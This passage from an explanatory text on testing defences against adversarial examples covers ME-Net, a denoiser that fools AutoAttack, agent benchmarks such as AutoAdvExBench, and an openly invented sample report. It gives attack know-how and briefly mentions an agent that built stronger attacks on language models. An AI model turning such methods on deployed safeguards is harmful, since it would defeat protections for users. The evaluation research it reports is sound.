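The same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the developers generated its training examples with the weaker attack, as the inventors of thermometer encoding had done. EOT also used 40 times as many gradient computations. Gao and colleagues later found that many small steps can average out randomness without EOT, so extra steps might have produced part of the same drop.

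Tramèr and colleagues then investigated why 15% remained. They found that the identity function was a poor stand-in, because the rebuilt pictures looked more like the ones with missing pixels than like the originals. But when they used the exact gradient for deleting pixels and the stand-in only for filling them in, the attack became slightly weaker. They then removed the pre-processing and attacked the classifier alone, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had made the classifier somewhat robust. The developers' intuition was therefore partly right, although deleting pixels from each upload added little protection.

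### A denoiser that misleads AutoAttack

Boytsov and colleagues show that an ordinary denoising network can cause a tester as much trouble as ME-Net, where trouble is expected because the defence is random and has a step without a usable gradient. Their denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the network's input to its output and normally helps gradients pass through. They placed the denoiser in front of an existing classifier with frozen weights and trained it on adversarial examples in extremely small steps, for at most one pass through the training data. The trained denoiser hardly changes a picture.

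They also built ensembles of three such systems, where one chosen at random answers each query. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the denoiser | Random ensemble of three, with denoisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's random search | 1% | 1% | 74% |
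| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% | 3% |

The denoiser makes the gradients misleading, which stops PGD but not the random search. Choosing a system at random mostly stops the random search. The search keeps a change if the model's output gets worse, but in the ensemble the output can also get worse because a different system was chosen. Together, the two measures block both kinds of attack in AutoAttack. BPDA still works because the denoiser leaves the picture almost unchanged.

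The strongest ensembles kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 71.1% and 59.6% for the best RobustBench models at the time. The tests used only 500 and 200 images, so those leads are within sampling error, but the drops to 5% and 0% under BPDA are far outside it. Using adversarially trained classifiers increased the false appearance of robustness. One such ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues built the attack on the classifier and transferred it.

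RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random, but people can still run AutoAttack on them. The software then shows a warning that is easy to miss and recommends its version for randomised defences. That version contains only gradient-based attacks, so a user who follows the advice doesn't run the random search. Randomness alone doesn't explain the failure, because ensembles of three differently designed networks without denoisers had slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the individual networks had on average under PGD.

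It is still unclear why so little training makes the gradients useless. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical errors and found none. The checks would have exposed the problem even without an explanation, because the random search beat PGD even on the ensemble, and accuracy stayed above zero when the attack was allowed to change any pixel to any value from black to white.

### The cost of adaptive tests, and whether AI systems can write them

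Adaptive tests need a lot of computation. For a purifier with 100 denoising steps, 200 rounds of PGD with 20 draws each require 400,000 runs of the diffusion network per image, each with a backward pass. A tester can save time by running fast attacks first and using slower ones only on the images where those fail. Testing fewer images also saves time. With 500 images, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points in either direction. Cutting the number of PGD rounds is a worse way to save time, because a weaker attack always overstates the defence's robustness.

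The tests also need skilled people. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively, because for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble later stopped AutoAttack despite being fragile. But the argument applies only to fixed attacks, and an AI agent that reads the defence's code can write a new attack for it.

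*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this. It contains 51 defences in the original research code or in other people's versions, and 24 that Google rewrote as exercises for a course. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy. The last two rows of the table are from the conference version, published in July 2025.

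| Agent | Exercises defeated | Research defences defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Pre-processing was a major obstacle for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, and most often failed on the others because they changed the input in complicated ways. It obtained gradients for 22, usually failing on the rest because a step had no simple differentiable version. It completed a one-step attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. It never found a way around obfuscated gradients.

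An agent may be unable to reach 100% on this benchmark, because some of the defences may be robust. If a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 60%, no attack within the budget can bring it below 45%. The scores come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, and the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may do considerably better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent that mainly recombined known ideas developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

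Agents are already cheap enough to add to a test. In the first version of the benchmark, using the models cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. If an agent's attack succeeds, the tester can confirm it by running the saved images through the frozen program. If the attack fails, the tester still has to design attacks by hand, because the agent may have got stuck on the code.

### An invented example of a report

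The table describes an invented defence, "ClearStep", which puts a short diffusion purifier in front of an ImageNet classifier. All the results are invented too. If tested only with unaware attacks, ClearStep would have scored 69.0%, almost twice its final score of 34.8%. It is far more robust than JPEG and loses the same amount of clean accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier is more robust than ClearStep but loses much more clean accuracy.

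| Item | Entry for ClearStep (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Worst-case robustness to untargeted attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything except the random numbers drawn for each upload |
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel value in the uploaded 512-by-512 PNG file |
| Budget | 4/255 in ℓ∞, measured on the saved file |
| Tries | Unlimited computation on a private copy, then one upload |
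| Pre-processing | Area scaling to 256 by 256; central crop to 224 by 224; noise of 20 brightness steps; 4 denoising steps |
| Readout | Most frequent answer in 15 draws; ties count as errors |
| Test images | 500, chosen at random and used in every row |
| Clean accuracy | 78.0% without the purifier, 74.2% with it |
| Clean cost | 3.8 percentage points |
| PGD by an attacker unaware of the purifier | 69.0% |
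| Random search, 5,000 queries | 61.0% |
| PGD with BPDA and EOT, 200 rounds, 20 draws per gradient | 58.4% |
| PGD with exact gradients and EOT, same settings | 36.2% |
| Robust accuracy: worst attack for each image, scored on fresh draws | 34.8% (95% interval 30.6% to 39.0%) |
| Check: larger budgets, exact gradients | 11.6% at 8/255, 0.8% at 16/255, 0% at 32/255 |
| Check: 400 rounds instead of 200, exact gradients | 35.4% |
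| Check: attacker knows the random numbers | 4.0% |
| Same attack without the purifier | 0% |
| JPEG with a clean cost of 3.8 points, adaptive attack | 5.2% |
| Adversarially trained classifier without the purifier, adaptive attack | 41.0%, with a clean cost of 12.4 points |
| Not tested | ℓ2 budgets, smooth changes, stickers, rotation, repeated uploads |
| Published material | Frozen program, model weights, attack code and all altered files |
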